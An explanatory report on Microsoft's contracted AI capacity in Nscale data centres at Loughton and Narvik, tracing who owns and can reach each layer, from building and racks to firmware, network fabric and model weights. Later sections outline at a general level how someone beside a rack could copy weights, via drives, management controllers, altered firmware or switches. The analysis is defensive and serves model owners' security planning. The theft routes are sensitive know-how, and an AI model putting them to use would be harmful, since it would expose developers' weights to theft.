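# Microsoft as a tenant in Nscale data centres at Loughton and Narvik, and who secures the model weights there

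## What Microsoft contracted for at Loughton and Narvik, and what remains

In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to take AI computing capacity from Nscale, a British company then little more than a year old, at Loughton, a town in Essex on the edge of London, and Narvik, a port in the far north of Norway. Microsoft gave up the Loughton capacity in October 2026, before any machine ran there. The Narvik contract stands, and the two companies enlarged it in April 2026. Such a deal puts Microsoft's AI services in a building that another company runs, which raises the question of who could get at the AI models on the machines there and whose job it is to stop them.

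A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which its developer produces through a long and costly training run. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called serving, or inference, and the machines that do it must have the weights loaded. So if Microsoft serves a model from Narvik, at least one full copy of the model's weights is there. The model may be Microsoft's own or another developer's that Microsoft offers to its customers. Microsoft's account of the Narvik deal, *The port town in Norway emerging as an AI hub* (Welsch, 2025), quotes a Microsoft executive on "the latest and most advanced AI services" but names no model.

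All the machines in these deals use Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the arithmetic of AI models. The contracts cover two generations, the GB300 and its successor Rubin, which is called Vera Rubin when it comes with Nvidia's matching Vera processor. Nvidia offers both in the NVL72 rack, a cabinet of 72 GPUs wired to work as one machine; SiliconANGLE gives that number for the Vera Rubin version. Racks are a more useful unit than chips for thinking about security, because people guard, repair and remove whole cabinets. Loughton's 23,040 GPUs would fill exactly 320 racks, and Narvik's first order of about 52,000 would fill about 722. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and a site of that size serving a popular model would probably hold many at once.

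Microsoft is a hyperscaler. It runs a worldwide general-purpose cloud, Azure, from which customers rent storage, ordinary servers and AI models. Nscale is a neocloud, one of a newer group of companies, including CoreWeave and Nebius, that mainly rent out GPU computing. Arkon Energy, an Australian supplier of crypto-mining infrastructure, spun it out in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI infrastucture provider Nscale secures 11bn in series B funding*. Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, was Nscale's partner at Narvik and is now its largest investor, with around 23 per cent, according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). The Business Times' *AI cloud firm Nscale faces investor pushback over IPO valuation* describes Microsoft as both an investor in Nscale and a client.

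Microsoft has data centres on several continents, but it was short of capacity and turned to newcomers such as Nscale. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025) reported from unnamed sources that by November 2025 Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds, about $23 billion of it to Nscale, and took the sums as evidence of a race to find enough computing power. A neocloud with land, a grid connection and an allocation of chips can shorten the wait. Neoclouds benefit too, because they need new contracts in order to borrow and build, as Portfolio's *Egymilliárd dolláros veszteség* (2026) explains. The hyperscaler gives up some control by becoming a tenant, with a hall or a set of machines to itself inside a site that another company runs. How much it gives up depends on whether it rents floor space or a finished computing service.

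### Loughton

On 16 September 2025, Nscale (2025) announced that it and Microsoft had "entered a commitment" on Nscale's Loughton campus. The site was to offer 50 megawatts of AI capacity, expandable to 90, and would initially house 23,040 GB300 GPUs, to be delivered in the first quarter of 2027. Azure services across the UK were to run on the GPUs.

Nscale announced two other British projects on the same day, neither of them part of Microsoft's tenancy. Under Stargate UK, OpenAI would "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs, and perhaps 31,000 in time. Another 4,600 were for an Nvidia cloud service. Together with Loughton, these projects make up Nscale's headline total of 58,640 GPUs, of which Microsoft's share was about two fifths.

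Six months later, in March 2026, the Guardian reported that the site was still in use as a scaffolding yard, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*. By all accounts, the obstacle was electricity. UK Power Networks, which owns the local grid across London and the south-east, reportedly told Nscale that it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s. IBTimes UK also cites a Financial Times count of 315 British data centre projects waiting for a connection. Their combined demand is 73 gigawatts, while Britain's peak demand is about 45 gigawatts. Developers will never build many of these projects.

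On Sunday 18 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had terminated the agreement, and Nscale confirmed the withdrawal the same day.

Most of the press attributed Microsoft's withdrawal to the late grid connection. Tech.eu wrote that Microsoft cancelled after it emerged that the site would probably have no power until after 2030, and ITPro titled its report *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. The Telegraph gave no specific reason. Nscale referred to an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue", but Microsoft has not publicly given the grid as its reason. It declined to comment to Reuters, whose report The Indian Express carried. Its only published explanation came from a spokesperson, who told ITPro that the company remained committed to its partnership with Nscale and added: "This decision relates to a single site."

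The power explanation is still very likely right, because a data hall is unusable without electricity and a wait of five years or more would outlast the useful life of the chips on order. But it is an inference from the sequence of events and from what Nscale said. None of these reports gives security as a reason, so the withdrawal cannot be taken as Microsoft's judgement of how well Nscale guards its sites.

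The terms on which Microsoft left are also unknown. In August 2026 Nscale agreed to supply Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with capacity from a campus in West Virginia. Anthropic may gain a right to terminate without liability if Nscale fails to deliver on time, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*, which relays the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics' account of Nscale's prospectus. A similar clause in Microsoft's Loughton contract would explain how it could leave, but it is not known whether the contract had one.

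Portfolio puts the lost deal at $3 billion. (The £2 billion that IBTimes UK mentions is a figure for the data centre, not the contract.) When Aker presented its third-quarter results, its chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, called Loughton a "minor contract" and said that its end was "expected". He had good reason to play down the loss, because he sits on Nscale's board and Aker's stake is worth around $3.3 billion at Nscale's March 2026 valuation. The figures partly support his description. Three billion dollars is about 3 per cent of the contract value of some $103 billion that Nscale reported in September, but about half the value of the original Narvik deal.

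Nscale insists it will still build at Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. According to ITPro, Microsoft was the only customer that had signed up. The site therefore has no tenant, no machines and no model weights to steal. If Nscale does find power and another customer, the terms Microsoft agreed in 2025 will be a poor guide to the new customer's terms.

### Narvik

Nscale and Aker launched the Narvik project in July 2025 with OpenAI, then its intended customer, under the name Stargate Norway. The target, as Nscale later restated it, was 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange that on 17 September 2025 Nscale, Aker and Microsoft signed "a binding five-year customer agreement" worth approximately $6.2 billion, with capacity to arrive in stages from 2026.

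That notice deserves more trust than an ordinary press release because Aker published it as inside information under European market abuse rules, which make an issuer answerable for misleading statements. Its wording is also firmer than that of the Loughton announcement a day earlier, in which the parties had only "entered a commitment", although the difference proves little about the contracts themselves. Aker added only one detail about the contents of the agreement, that it had "standard commercial terms and safeguards". In a notice to investors, the phrase most likely refers to commercial protections, such as remedies for late delivery, so it is not evidence of security measures.

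A month later, Nscale (2025) put the Narvik order at approximately 52,000 GB300 GPUs. If all of them ran around the clock for five years, they would deliver about 2.28 billion GPU-hours, so $6.2 billion works out at roughly $2.70 an hour. The true price per hour delivered is probably higher, because the machines come in stages. If the average GPU were available for only four of the five years, the price would be about $3.40. It depends on whether the five years run from the signing, from the first delivery or separately for each stage, which the parties have not published. The same calculation for Loughton, at $3 billion, gives about $3 an hour, assuming it was also a five-year deal.

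Microsoft's counterparty has changed since the signing. In September 2025 the Norwegian side of the deal was a joint venture between Aker and Nscale that the two had not yet formally set up. Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that Aker agreed that month to invest $285 million in cash and land in Nscale itself, including the land for the data centre, in return for 9.3 per cent of the company. On 9 March 2026 Nscale (2026) announced an agreement to bring the joint venture fully into Nscale. Aker remained a leading shareholder, and Eriksen, who said the step put "delivery and governance under one roof", kept his seat on the board. Nscale, a young company, now backs the contract alone, although Aker, an industrial group founded in 1841, had helped to sign it.

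According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had been in talks for capacity at the campus but did not reach an agreement with Nscale, and Microsoft took the space. On 14 April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft's expanded agreement would add more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs, about 417 racks if they come in the NVL72 format, for delivery in 2027. Nscale gave the size of the whole campus as 230 megawatts but did not give a price for the expansion, so the $6.2 billion covers only the first order. Besides being faster, Rubin racks offer stronger encryption between their parts than GB300 racks do.

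OpenAI's models may still run at Narvik, even though OpenAI is no longer a prospective tenant there. Azure customers can use OpenAI's models, and Microsoft may decide to serve some of those models from Narvik. OpenAI would then have a contract with Microsoft but none with Nscale.

The April announcement also described Narvik as a project "solely managed by Nscale". That changed in July, at least for the building, when Nscale formed a joint venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the data centre facilities in the Narvik area, as Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reported. The companies involved on the Norwegian side therefore changed twice within five months, and an assessment of the site from early 2026 would name the wrong ones.

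### What is running at Narvik now

The Aker notice promised capacity in stages from 2026. Whether any of it has arrived is surprisingly hard to establish.

The best evidence on the buildings comes from their contractor, the Norwegian firm Hent. It had an order for one 25-megawatt building, and by the start of September 2026 it had contracts for three, totalling 100 megawatts. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, took this from a stock exchange notice by Hent's owner, Sentia. Work had begun, and the plan was to finish in 2027. Fenstad does not say whether the first building was ready for machines.

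Loughton's published figures imply about 2.2 kilowatts for each GB300 GPU, and the figures for a site in Texas, where Nscale plans 104,000 of them in about 240 megawatts, imply about 2.3. At those rates, a 25-megawatt building holds roughly 11,000 GPUs, and all three buildings hold between 43,000 and 46,000. The buildings Hent was contracted to build as of September would therefore not quite house Microsoft's first order, let alone the Rubin machines. More construction has to follow, and Nscale has at least sketched how to pay for it. The financing it arranged for Narvik in May includes an option for a further 115 megawatts, half of the 230, though the banks have not committed to it (Nscale, 2026).

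A second limit comes from Nscale's own count of working chips. ServerNews reports that the company's November prospectus claimed about 50,000 active GPUs at seven sites, up from 25,000 at five sites in the version dated 31 August. Narvik's first order alone is for about 52,000. Unless Nscale's count leaves something out, that order cannot be complete, and it is probably far from it, since the active chips are spread over seven sites. ServerNews does not list the sites, so it is unclear whether Narvik is one of them. Nscale also reported in November that it had switched on its first Vera Rubin NVL72 servers, but it did not say at which site, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*.

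The widely repeated report that only 6.4 of 30 megawatts were running at Nscale's "flagship site in Norway" is probably about Glomfjord, not Narvik. The figure appears in The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says*, a Bloomberg story, which also reported that the site was six months late. The Business Times' later story on the share listing placed the delayed facility "just north of the Arctic Circle" and blamed cooling leaks, local regulations, construction delays and a fire. Neither story names the site, but Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* lists Glomfjord with 30 megawatts of capacity, already operating with prefabricated units, and Narvik separately with 230 megawatts planned. Glomfjord also fits the reported location better, because it lies just inside the Arctic Circle, while Microsoft describes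 Narvik as more than 200 kilometres north of it.

The site in these stories is probably Glomfjord, since it fits both the size and the location and Narvik fits neither. Some doubt remains because the word "flagship" suggests Narvik, which is much the larger project, and a journalist could have mixed the two up. Either way, the stories do not establish that 6.4 megawatts of Microsoft's machines are live at Narvik, or that Narvik is exactly six months behind.

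Fenstad still names OpenAI as the customer at Narvik, but that line looks like a leftover from 2025. Bloomberg's April report and Nscale's announcement, which includes a statement from a Microsoft executive, are better evidence of who the customer is.

In mid-November 2026, then, either nothing of Microsoft's is running at Narvik yet, or only a first part of the GB300 order is. Most of the racks that will hold weights there are still to come. This matters to a model owner because it is far easier to ask for a locked cage, a particular kind of rack or a right of inspection before the machines are in place.

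### The other contracts between the two companies

In October 2025 Nscale announced contracts with Microsoft for approximately 200,000 GB300 GPUs at four sites: about 104,000 in Texas, 52,000 at Narvik, 23,000 at Loughton and 12,600 at Sines in Portugal. These add up to 191,600, or about 168,600 without Loughton. Microsoft has since ordered Rubin chips as well, more than 30,000 for Narvik and more than 66,000 for Sines, the latter according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. In March 2026 Nscale (2026) also announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia. Nscale has since agreed to supply Anthropic from the same campus, and the letter's status is unclear. The published totals differ because they cover different things. Bloomberg's $23 billion dates from November 2025 and covers the GB300 deals. SiliconANGLE gives $14 billion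 and 300,000 chips, but the chip count conflicts with Nscale's own figures, in which 300,000 was the target for all its customers worldwide. Nayar's *Microsoft Reportedly Steps Back From Renewing Data Center Contract With Nvidia-Backed Nscale* gives Microsoft 42 per cent of Nscale's $103 billion in contracts, or about $43 billion, which presumably includes the Rubin orders and may or may not still have included Loughton.

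Nscale's statements about Texas show that its announcements can be wrong. In October 2025 it said that Microsoft held an option on a second phase of 700 megawatts there, and it did not correct this for more than a year. On 5 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had turned down an option to expand, according to CNA's *Microsoft rejects multibillion-dollar AI deal with UK's Nscale, FT reports*. Nscale amended its announcement the same day. Portfolio explains that the option was for about 500 megawatts on a neighbouring plot that belongs to Nscale. Microsoft's reason was again the wait for an energy connection, according to Nayar, who relies on Bloomberg. Much of what outsiders know about Narvik, including the number of GPUs, comes from similar announcements.

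Nscale's planned stock market listing may reveal more about its contracts with Microsoft. On 18 September 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a listing in New York. US rules generally require a company going public to file its material contracts, though it may redact sensitive terms. The text of the Microsoft contracts is not yet known to be public. The listing is in some doubt. Nscale hoped for a valuation of $30 billion to $35 billion, but The Business Times reported that some investors thought $16 billion to $19 billion more realistic. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale considers delaying $35 billion IPO* relays a Telegraph report of 10 November that executives were considering a delay until 2027. Two days after that report, Nscale amended its filing, still without terms for the offer. CNA's *Nscale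 expects 14-fold revenue surge in amended IPO filing* reports that the company expects a net loss of $1.7 billion on revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026. Nayar reports that Microsoft's Norwegian and Portuguese contracts with Nscale remain active.

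## Who owns and runs each layer of the site

Model weights served from Narvik would sit in the memory of GPUs, which are mounted in racks in a hall that needs power and cooling. Several kinds of software, each with its own administrators, run between those GPUs and Azure's customers. The type of tenancy determines which of these layers Microsoft owns and runs and which are left to Nscale. Data centre customers choose among four main types.

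### Four forms of tenancy

A tenant has the most control if it leases a powered building. The landlord provides a shell with a grid connection, and sometimes finished halls. The tenant buys the GPUs, installs all the software and runs the site with its own staff or contractors, so it also decides who gets an access pass. The landlord can enter only as the lease allows, typically for inspections, structural repairs and emergencies.

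In colocation, the tenant owns its GPUs and installs all the software on them, but keeps them in a building run by another company, the site operator. The operator supplies electricity, cooling and guards. The tenant's machines usually stand in a locked cage or a separate hall, which the tenant's engineers can enter. The operator's staff can also enter when they need to, for example to fix a leaking pipe. Many tenants also pay for remote hands, site staff who reseat cables or swap failed parts on the tenant's instruction.

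With bare metal, the supplier owns the machines, and it buys, wires up and repairs the GPUs. The tenant rents whole physical servers without the supplier's virtualisation software, and installs the operating system and everything above it. The supplier's technicians routinely handle the servers, but the tenant's employees may never visit the hall. Firmware, the low-level software inside the server's components, is already in place when the tenant arrives, and the contract has to settle who may change it afterwards.

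In a managed cloud service, the supplier also runs the software that allocates the machines, usually including a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical server into several virtual ones. The tenant gets virtual machines, or just an address to which it sends requests, and never needs to enter the building. A hypervisor can normally read the memory of the virtual machines it hosts, so the supplier's administrators could copy weights without physical access to the servers.

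The security of weights changes most between colocation and bare metal, because from bare metal onward the company that guards the machines also owns them and has its own reasons to open them.

Nscale's profile for a trade event lists bare-metal servers, virtualised servers, managed Kubernetes (software that spreads programs across many servers) and a service for running models. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the bare-metal clusters are meant for customers with more advanced requirements and come without Kubernetes or other preinstalled software. Microsoft may not have bought anything from this list. The Business Times reported from the share filing that Microsoft and Anthropic together account for around 85 per cent of Nscale's contracts, and a customer of that size can usually negotiate its own mix of services.

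### What Microsoft most likely bought

Outsiders do not have the text of the Narvik contract, so they have to infer what kind of contract it is from the wording of the announcements, the price and how Nscale pays for its chips.

The wording weakly favours a computing service. Aker told the stock exchange that the agreement "secures Microsoft's access to high-performance AI compute capacity", and Tech.eu described the Loughton contract as a deal to lease compute capacity. In its October 2025 announcement, Nscale promised Microsoft "NVIDIA AI infrastructure services" in Texas and in Sines, Portugal, but for Narvik it wrote of delivering GPUs to Microsoft, which on its own could even mean a sale. Jon Tinter, the Microsoft executive responsible for business development, praised Nscale's experience in "providing AI infrastructure services at scale" in the same announcement, referring to the agreement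 as a whole.

The price is better evidence that Microsoft is renting GPUs as well as space. Spread over the first order of about 52,000 GPUs, $6.2 billion is about $119,000 per GPU. If each GPU needs 2.2 to 2.3 kilowatts, Microsoft is paying roughly $860 to $900 per kilowatt per month over five years. Finished data hall space usually rents for a couple of hundred dollars per kilowatt per month, and electricity in northern Norway is too cheap to make up the difference, so the price makes sense only if it includes the machines. A five-year term also suits a rental of GPUs, which age quickly, better than a lease of a building.

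Nscale's financing fits this reading. Aker said cash from the Microsoft agreement would help fund the project's capital expenditure, which would be odd if Microsoft were buying the expensive hardware itself. In February 2026 Nscale signed a $1.4 billion loan, secured on the GPUs it would buy, to equip several European contracts (Nscale, 2026). Narvik was Microsoft's largest order with Nscale in Europe at the time, so it is an obvious candidate for the money. Nscale separately raised $790 million for the campus from lenders that include ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea and Export Finance Norway, the Norwegian state's export credit agency.

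Nscale arranged loans of up to $1.85 billion for a campus in Ward County, Texas, and up to $1.2 billion for one in Madison, North Carolina, mainly to buy GPUs and related networking, storage and liquid-cooling equipment. The borrower in Texas is a company created for the purpose, Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV. If Nscale has done the same in Norway, the legal owner of the racks may be a little-known subsidiary, and its lenders may have a claim on the hardware.

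Nscale's prospectus describes the business as a whole in similar terms. In CNA's summary, the company provides compute, power and data centres, as well as software for training and running AI models. ServerNews reports that customers with active contracts pay on "take-or-pay" terms, meaning they owe the money whether or not they use the capacity. The contracts together involve about 461,000 AI chips. Nscale has to finance the hardware for Anthropic's $44.6 billion contract itself, whereas a company that only let out halls would leave that to its customers. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, reports that the project still lacks financing.

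All of this describes Nscale's business in general, not the service at Narvik. If the share listing makes the contract public, its clauses could show who owns the equipment, what software Nscale installs before handover, and who may enter the halls.

Nscale almost certainly owns the GPUs at Narvik, or will own them once they arrive, which rules out a plain lease and colocation of Microsoft's own machines. The best guess is that Nscale provides them as bare metal rather than as a managed service, but this is less certain. Microsoft already has its own hypervisor and cloud software. It would gain little from running Azure on top of a much smaller company's equivalents, and doing so would give that company's administrators a way into the memory. However, Josh Payne, Nscale's founder, said in Aker's notice that Nscale's approach was "bringing together data centres, GPUs and orchestration". Orchestration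 is software that assigns work to machines, so Nscale may supply some of it at Narvik, though the remark sounds like a general sales pitch.

Independent testing does not clarify who runs each layer. In *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they could not get access to any Nscale GPUs, either directly or through partners that advertise them.

A conclusion about Narvik may not hold for Nscale's other sites. When Nscale announced the West Virginia letter of intent in March 2026, it described an "initial multi-year compute services term alongside a long-term data centre lease structure". Nscale was to build and operate the site. It did not explain in the announcement how the compute term and the lease fit together. One plausible reading is that Microsoft would first rent Nscale's machines and later keep the building for its own. In that case, the duty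 to secure the racks would pass from Nscale to Microsoft during the tenancy, even though the site and the parties to the contract stayed the same.

Microsoft and Nscale may never sign a lease. A letter of intent normally leaves the parties free to walk away, and The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* still called the Microsoft arrangement a letter of intent months later. But the letter shows that Microsoft was willing to consider leasing from Nscale, so each site needs its own assessment.

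### Whose weights would run at Narvik

Microsoft and Nscale have not publicly named any model that runs or will run at Narvik. The announcements mention only customers. Tinter spoke of "Microsoft Cloud customers" in Aker's notice, and he said in Nscale's announcement of the April 2026 expansion that Microsoft's customers would have "access to the advanced AI infrastructure they need".

The weights could belong to Microsoft, OpenAI, the other developers whose models Azure offers, or Azure's customers. The customers may rent the GPUs and load weights they have trained or adapted, which is arguably the most natural meaning of "access to infrastructure". No public evidence favours one of these possibilities over the others. The machines might also do training part of the time, in which case they would hold unfinished weights as well.

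Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a thief at Narvik would gain nothing from copying those. The loss would be greatest for a leading model whose developer keeps the weights secret. A company that has adapted a published model with confidential data also has something to lose, although fewer people would want to steal that model.

Microsoft can change which models run on the machines at any time by copying different files to them, so even a reliable list would soon be out of date. Nscale may not know which models are running either, because a bare-metal supplier does not need to know. A developer that wants to keep its weights away from partner sites therefore has to take this up with Microsoft, ideally with a contract that specifies where Microsoft may load them.

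### The layers at Narvik and Loughton

The table below assumes that Microsoft rents bare metal at Narvik and would have done so at Loughton. The column on who should secure each layer is based on who controls that layer day to day, because only that company can lock it. This column is a judgement about sensible practice, not a report of what the contracts require. In the last two columns, "documented" means a company announcement or press report states the point, and "inferred" means it follows from the evidence above.

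| Layer | Owner | Who can reach it | Who should secure it | Narvik | Loughton as designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Nscale | Nscale, its builders and its guards; at Narvik also the joint venture with Nordkraft | Nscale, with the joint venture at Narvik | Documented | Documented as Nscale's campus; title to the land unknown |
| Power and cooling | Nscale on the site, the grid company outside it | Plant staff and maintenance firms | The company that runs the plant | Joint venture's role documented; ownership inferred | Inferred |
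| Racks | Nscale or a subsidiary, perhaps with lenders holding a claim | Nscale's technicians and the manufacturers' engineers; Microsoft's staff on unknown terms | Nscale, with checks by Microsoft | Inferred | Inferred |
| Firmware | Nvidia and the server maker, who write it | Anyone with control of the servers' management computers | Nscale and Microsoft, as their contract divides it | Unknown | Unknown |
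| Fabric | Nscale | Nscale's technicians and whoever configures the switches | The company that configures the switches | Ownership inferred; control unknown | Ownership inferred; control unknown |
| Host software | Microsoft | Microsoft's administrators; Nscale's too if the service is managed | Microsoft | Inferred | Inferred |
| Azure services | Microsoft | Microsoft's administrators, and customers through their accounts | Microsoft | Use for Microsoft's cloud customers documented | Documented |
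| Weights | Microsoft, OpenAI, another developer or an Azure customer | Microsoft's administrators, and possibly anyone who controls a lower layer | Microsoft, on the model owner's behalf | Unknown | Unknown; none ever arrived |

The table is most reliable for the top and bottom layers of the site and least reliable for those in between. Nscale's hold on the Narvik land is clear from the land-for-shares deal with Aker that Bloomberg reported, and Azure clearly belongs to Microsoft. The doubtful rows are firmware and the fabric, the high-speed network that joins a cluster's GPUs and servers.

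Firmware matters because it starts before the operating system and can undermine whatever Microsoft installs afterwards. Nvidia writes the firmware for its GPUs. Nscale said that it was working with Dell on the Microsoft contracts, so Dell probably supplies the servers and their firmware, though Nscale did not specify which parts would be Dell's at Narvik. Each server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can restart the server, reinstall its software and change its firmware even when the main system is off. Either Nscale or Microsoft could hold the passwords to these controllers under an arrangement described as "bare metal". If Nscale keeps them, it can access the servers without going through Microsoft's software. If it hands them to Microsoft, Nscale's technicians have to ask Microsoft before they can carry out some repairs.

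Control of the fabric is uncertain for a similar reason. In the United States, Nscale's loans pay for the network equipment as well as the GPUs, and Nscale probably owns the switches at Narvik too, but another company could configure them. Microsoft could insist on managing the network itself, since a model that spans many GPUs constantly sends data across the fabric, and someone who controls the switches might be able to copy or divert that data.

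Control of a lower layer does not automatically give access to the weights, because encryption can keep them unreadable to the machine's owner. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft uses this kind of encryption at Narvik.

### Sines and the longer chain

At Sines, on the Portuguese coast, Start Campus is building and operating the data centre campus, and Nscale is a customer that installs GPUs there for Microsoft. The first building is for Microsoft's GB300 order, and the Rubin GPUs are to follow from late 2027, as Nscale (2026) announced in May. Model weights held there would depend on Start Campus for the building, Nscale for the machines and Microsoft for the cloud software, and a fourth company might own them.

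Start Campus offers powered shells, finished halls and buildings made to a customer's design, and could have any of these arrangements with Nscale. With a powered shell, Nscale would fit out the halls and could limit the landlord's staff to the outside of the building. With finished halls, Start Campus's technicians would probably maintain the cooling and need regular entry. Nscale is putting €465 million into a second building of 200 megawatts and another €230 million into shared infrastructure, a large investment for a company that only rents floor space. Its announcement does not make clear who will own the new building.

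For Microsoft, the extra company makes it harder to enforce security rules. Suppose Microsoft wants a background check on every technician who enters the hall. Its contract is with Nscale, so Nscale has to write the same requirement into its agreement with Start Campus, which may in turn have to impose it on a cooling contractor. If either company leaves the clause out, Microsoft has little direct claim on the technician's employer. A developer whose model runs at Sines is one contract further from that employer. Microsoft's campus in Texas also involves an extra company, because Nscale leases that site from Ionic Digital.

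The chain of companies at Narvik is shorter because Nscale holds the land. This is typical of Nscale. ServerNews reports that about 1 gigawatt of the company's 1.37 gigawatts of active and contracted capacity is at its own sites and only 165 megawatts is in colocation. But Nscale's joint venture with Nordkraft has added a company at Narvik too. It is not publicly known whether the people who maintain the cooling beside Microsoft's racks will work for Nscale, Nordkraft, the joint venture or a contractor.

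## Who can physically reach the machines

Nordscale Operations, a joint venture between Nscale and Nordkraft, will run the site at Kvandal, outside Narvik, where Microsoft's racks are to stand. Nscale owns 51 per cent of it and Nordkraft 49 per cent, as Nscale (2026) announced in July. Nordscale plans to use other firms for cleaning, logistics, maintenance and "specialist technical services". The people with a reason to enter a GPU hall, including guards and staff from the server and chip makers, will probably work for six or more employers, but Microsoft's contract for Narvik is only with Nscale.

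### The people who enter a hall

Guards control the doors but have no need to touch a rack. At Glomfjord, the security firm Securitas supplies the guards. An Nscale manager supervises the firm and oversees identity checks, escorts and contractors' access, according to Nscale's job advertisement *Datacenter Security Manager (Glomfjord)*. Nscale also uses contract guards in the United States, judging by its *Data Center Security Manager* advertisement, so it will probably do the same at Narvik. The security firm would then vet its own guards. Nobody escorts a guard, and at night the guards may hold the only keys on site, so it makes sense to let them open the hall but not the racks.

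Repair technicians may have to touch anything in a rack, including servers, drives, cables and switches. Nscale seems to be hiring them itself instead of leaving this to Nordscale. Nscale's *Infrastructure Operations Engineer (Narvik)* advertises for a shift worker to handle installations, upgrades, critical incidents and customers' support requests. The engineer must also be available to travel to other sites, so engineers from elsewhere will presumably work at Narvik at times. If Microsoft wants to vet everyone who opens its racks to the same standard, that standard has to cover Nscale's technicians at every site. The advertisement does not mention a background check, although employers often leave that to a later stage of hiring. Technicians normally work without an escort and often escort others.

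Unlike remote hands in colocation, these technicians may open a server either at Microsoft's request or on Nscale's own initiative, for instance to replace a part that looks likely to fail. The two kinds of visit look the same on camera, so Microsoft can tell them apart only if every visit needs a work order that Microsoft has seen.

Engineers from Nvidia and the server maker, probably Dell, come for faults that the site's technicians cannot fix. They bring laptops and spare parts, and may need to open a server, run diagnostic tools and change firmware. Their own employers vet them. At one of Nscale's Norwegian sites, the operations manager is accountable for every device and works with clients and outside vendors, according to WeAreDevelopers' *Infrastructure Operations Manager Norway*. An escort for the engineers would probably come from that manager's team. Such visits are rare enough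 for an escort to be practical, but the escort has to understand the work well enough to recognise, for example, a diagnostic cable.

Cooling contractors work closer to the weights than they did in older data centres. Air-cooled halls need little plumbing near the servers, but in an NVL72 rack pipes carry coolant to the chips themselves. Electricians work on the power supply behind the same cabinets, though neither trade needs to open a server. At Glomfjord an Nscale facilities manager supervises outside firms for power and cooling, according to Nscale's *Facilities Manager*, and Nordscale will presumably do so at Narvik. Repairing cooling leaks at Glomfjord took several weeks, according to ServerNews, citing Datacenter Dynamics, and escorting every plumber for that long would occupy much of a small team.

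Microsoft's staff may never need to enter the data centres if Nscale maintains the machines. A merger filing on the Narvik venture, published by the Norwegian competition authority (Konkurransetilsynet, 2025), describes this arrangement as normal for rented virtual servers, though that description is not about Microsoft's contract. Microsoft could still station a few people, whom it would vet itself, at Narvik to escort visitors and inspect racks.

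### Builders beside live halls

Construction workers will be by far the largest group on the site, with a peak of 1,500 according to Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026), which relays a report in TIME. Their employers, Hent and other contractors, decide how carefully to check them.

Builders will still be on site when the first machines are running, because Nscale is to deliver the capacity in stages. Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, expected the first data centre at Narvik to be ready in 2027, and Blackridge Research's *Vattenfall and Nscale Sign Long-Term Renewable Power Deal* also gives 2027 as the start of operations. These dates make it less likely that any of Microsoft's machines are already running there. Hent is due to finish all three of its buildings in the same year, but if Nscale takes up its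 option to finance another 115 megawatts, construction will continue beside halls that hold weights.

Glomfjord is already in this position. ServerNews identifies it as the partly running site in the reports of delays, and says Nscale moored a floating hotel nearby so that builders could live closer to the work.

Nscale has advertised for a *Health & Safety Site Director (KU)* at Narvik to manage the dangers of "simultaneous activities" by many contractors. The job is about preventing accidents, but crowding also helps a thief. On a site where new workers arrive every week, a stranger in a helmet attracts no attention. A fence and a separate gate can keep most builders away from a finished building. This is harder when they connect a new hall to power, cooling or network lines that a live hall also uses, because some of them then have to work on the live side.

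Builders can also create weaknesses before any machine arrives, such as a badly placed cable duct or a device hidden behind a panel. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on physical security, warns that mistakes during design and construction can affect the finished data centre. It recommends sharing sensitive design information only with those who need it. Nscale could inspect each hall before the racks arrive, change its locks and cancel the builders' badges.

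### What someone beside a rack can do

An NVL72 rack holds 18 compute trays, flat units that slide out like drawers, with four GPUs in each. A tray usually has its own drives, which may hold a copy of the weights so that the server can restart quickly.

The simplest way to steal the weights is to take a drive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, and a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive if the thief cannot get the keys. Microsoft encrypts all data on the storage devices behind its online services, with keys that its data centre technicians cannot use. If it does the same at Narvik, a thief could not read the weights on a stolen drive. Stealing a GPU would not yield the weights either, because its memory empties soon after the power goes off. Attacks on the memory of a running machine are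 harder and require different defences.

Someone beside the rack can also connect to a server's management port, which leads to the baseboard management controller (BMC). What they can do there depends mainly on whether they can log in.

Swapping a part is slower and takes more skill, but a component with altered firmware could weaken a server's protections after the technician has left. Microsoft says its server equipment has a hardware root of trust, a component that checks that other parts, including the baseboard management controller (BMC), are genuine and unaltered. Servers that Nscale buys from Dell may have a similar check, but not necessarily Microsoft's.

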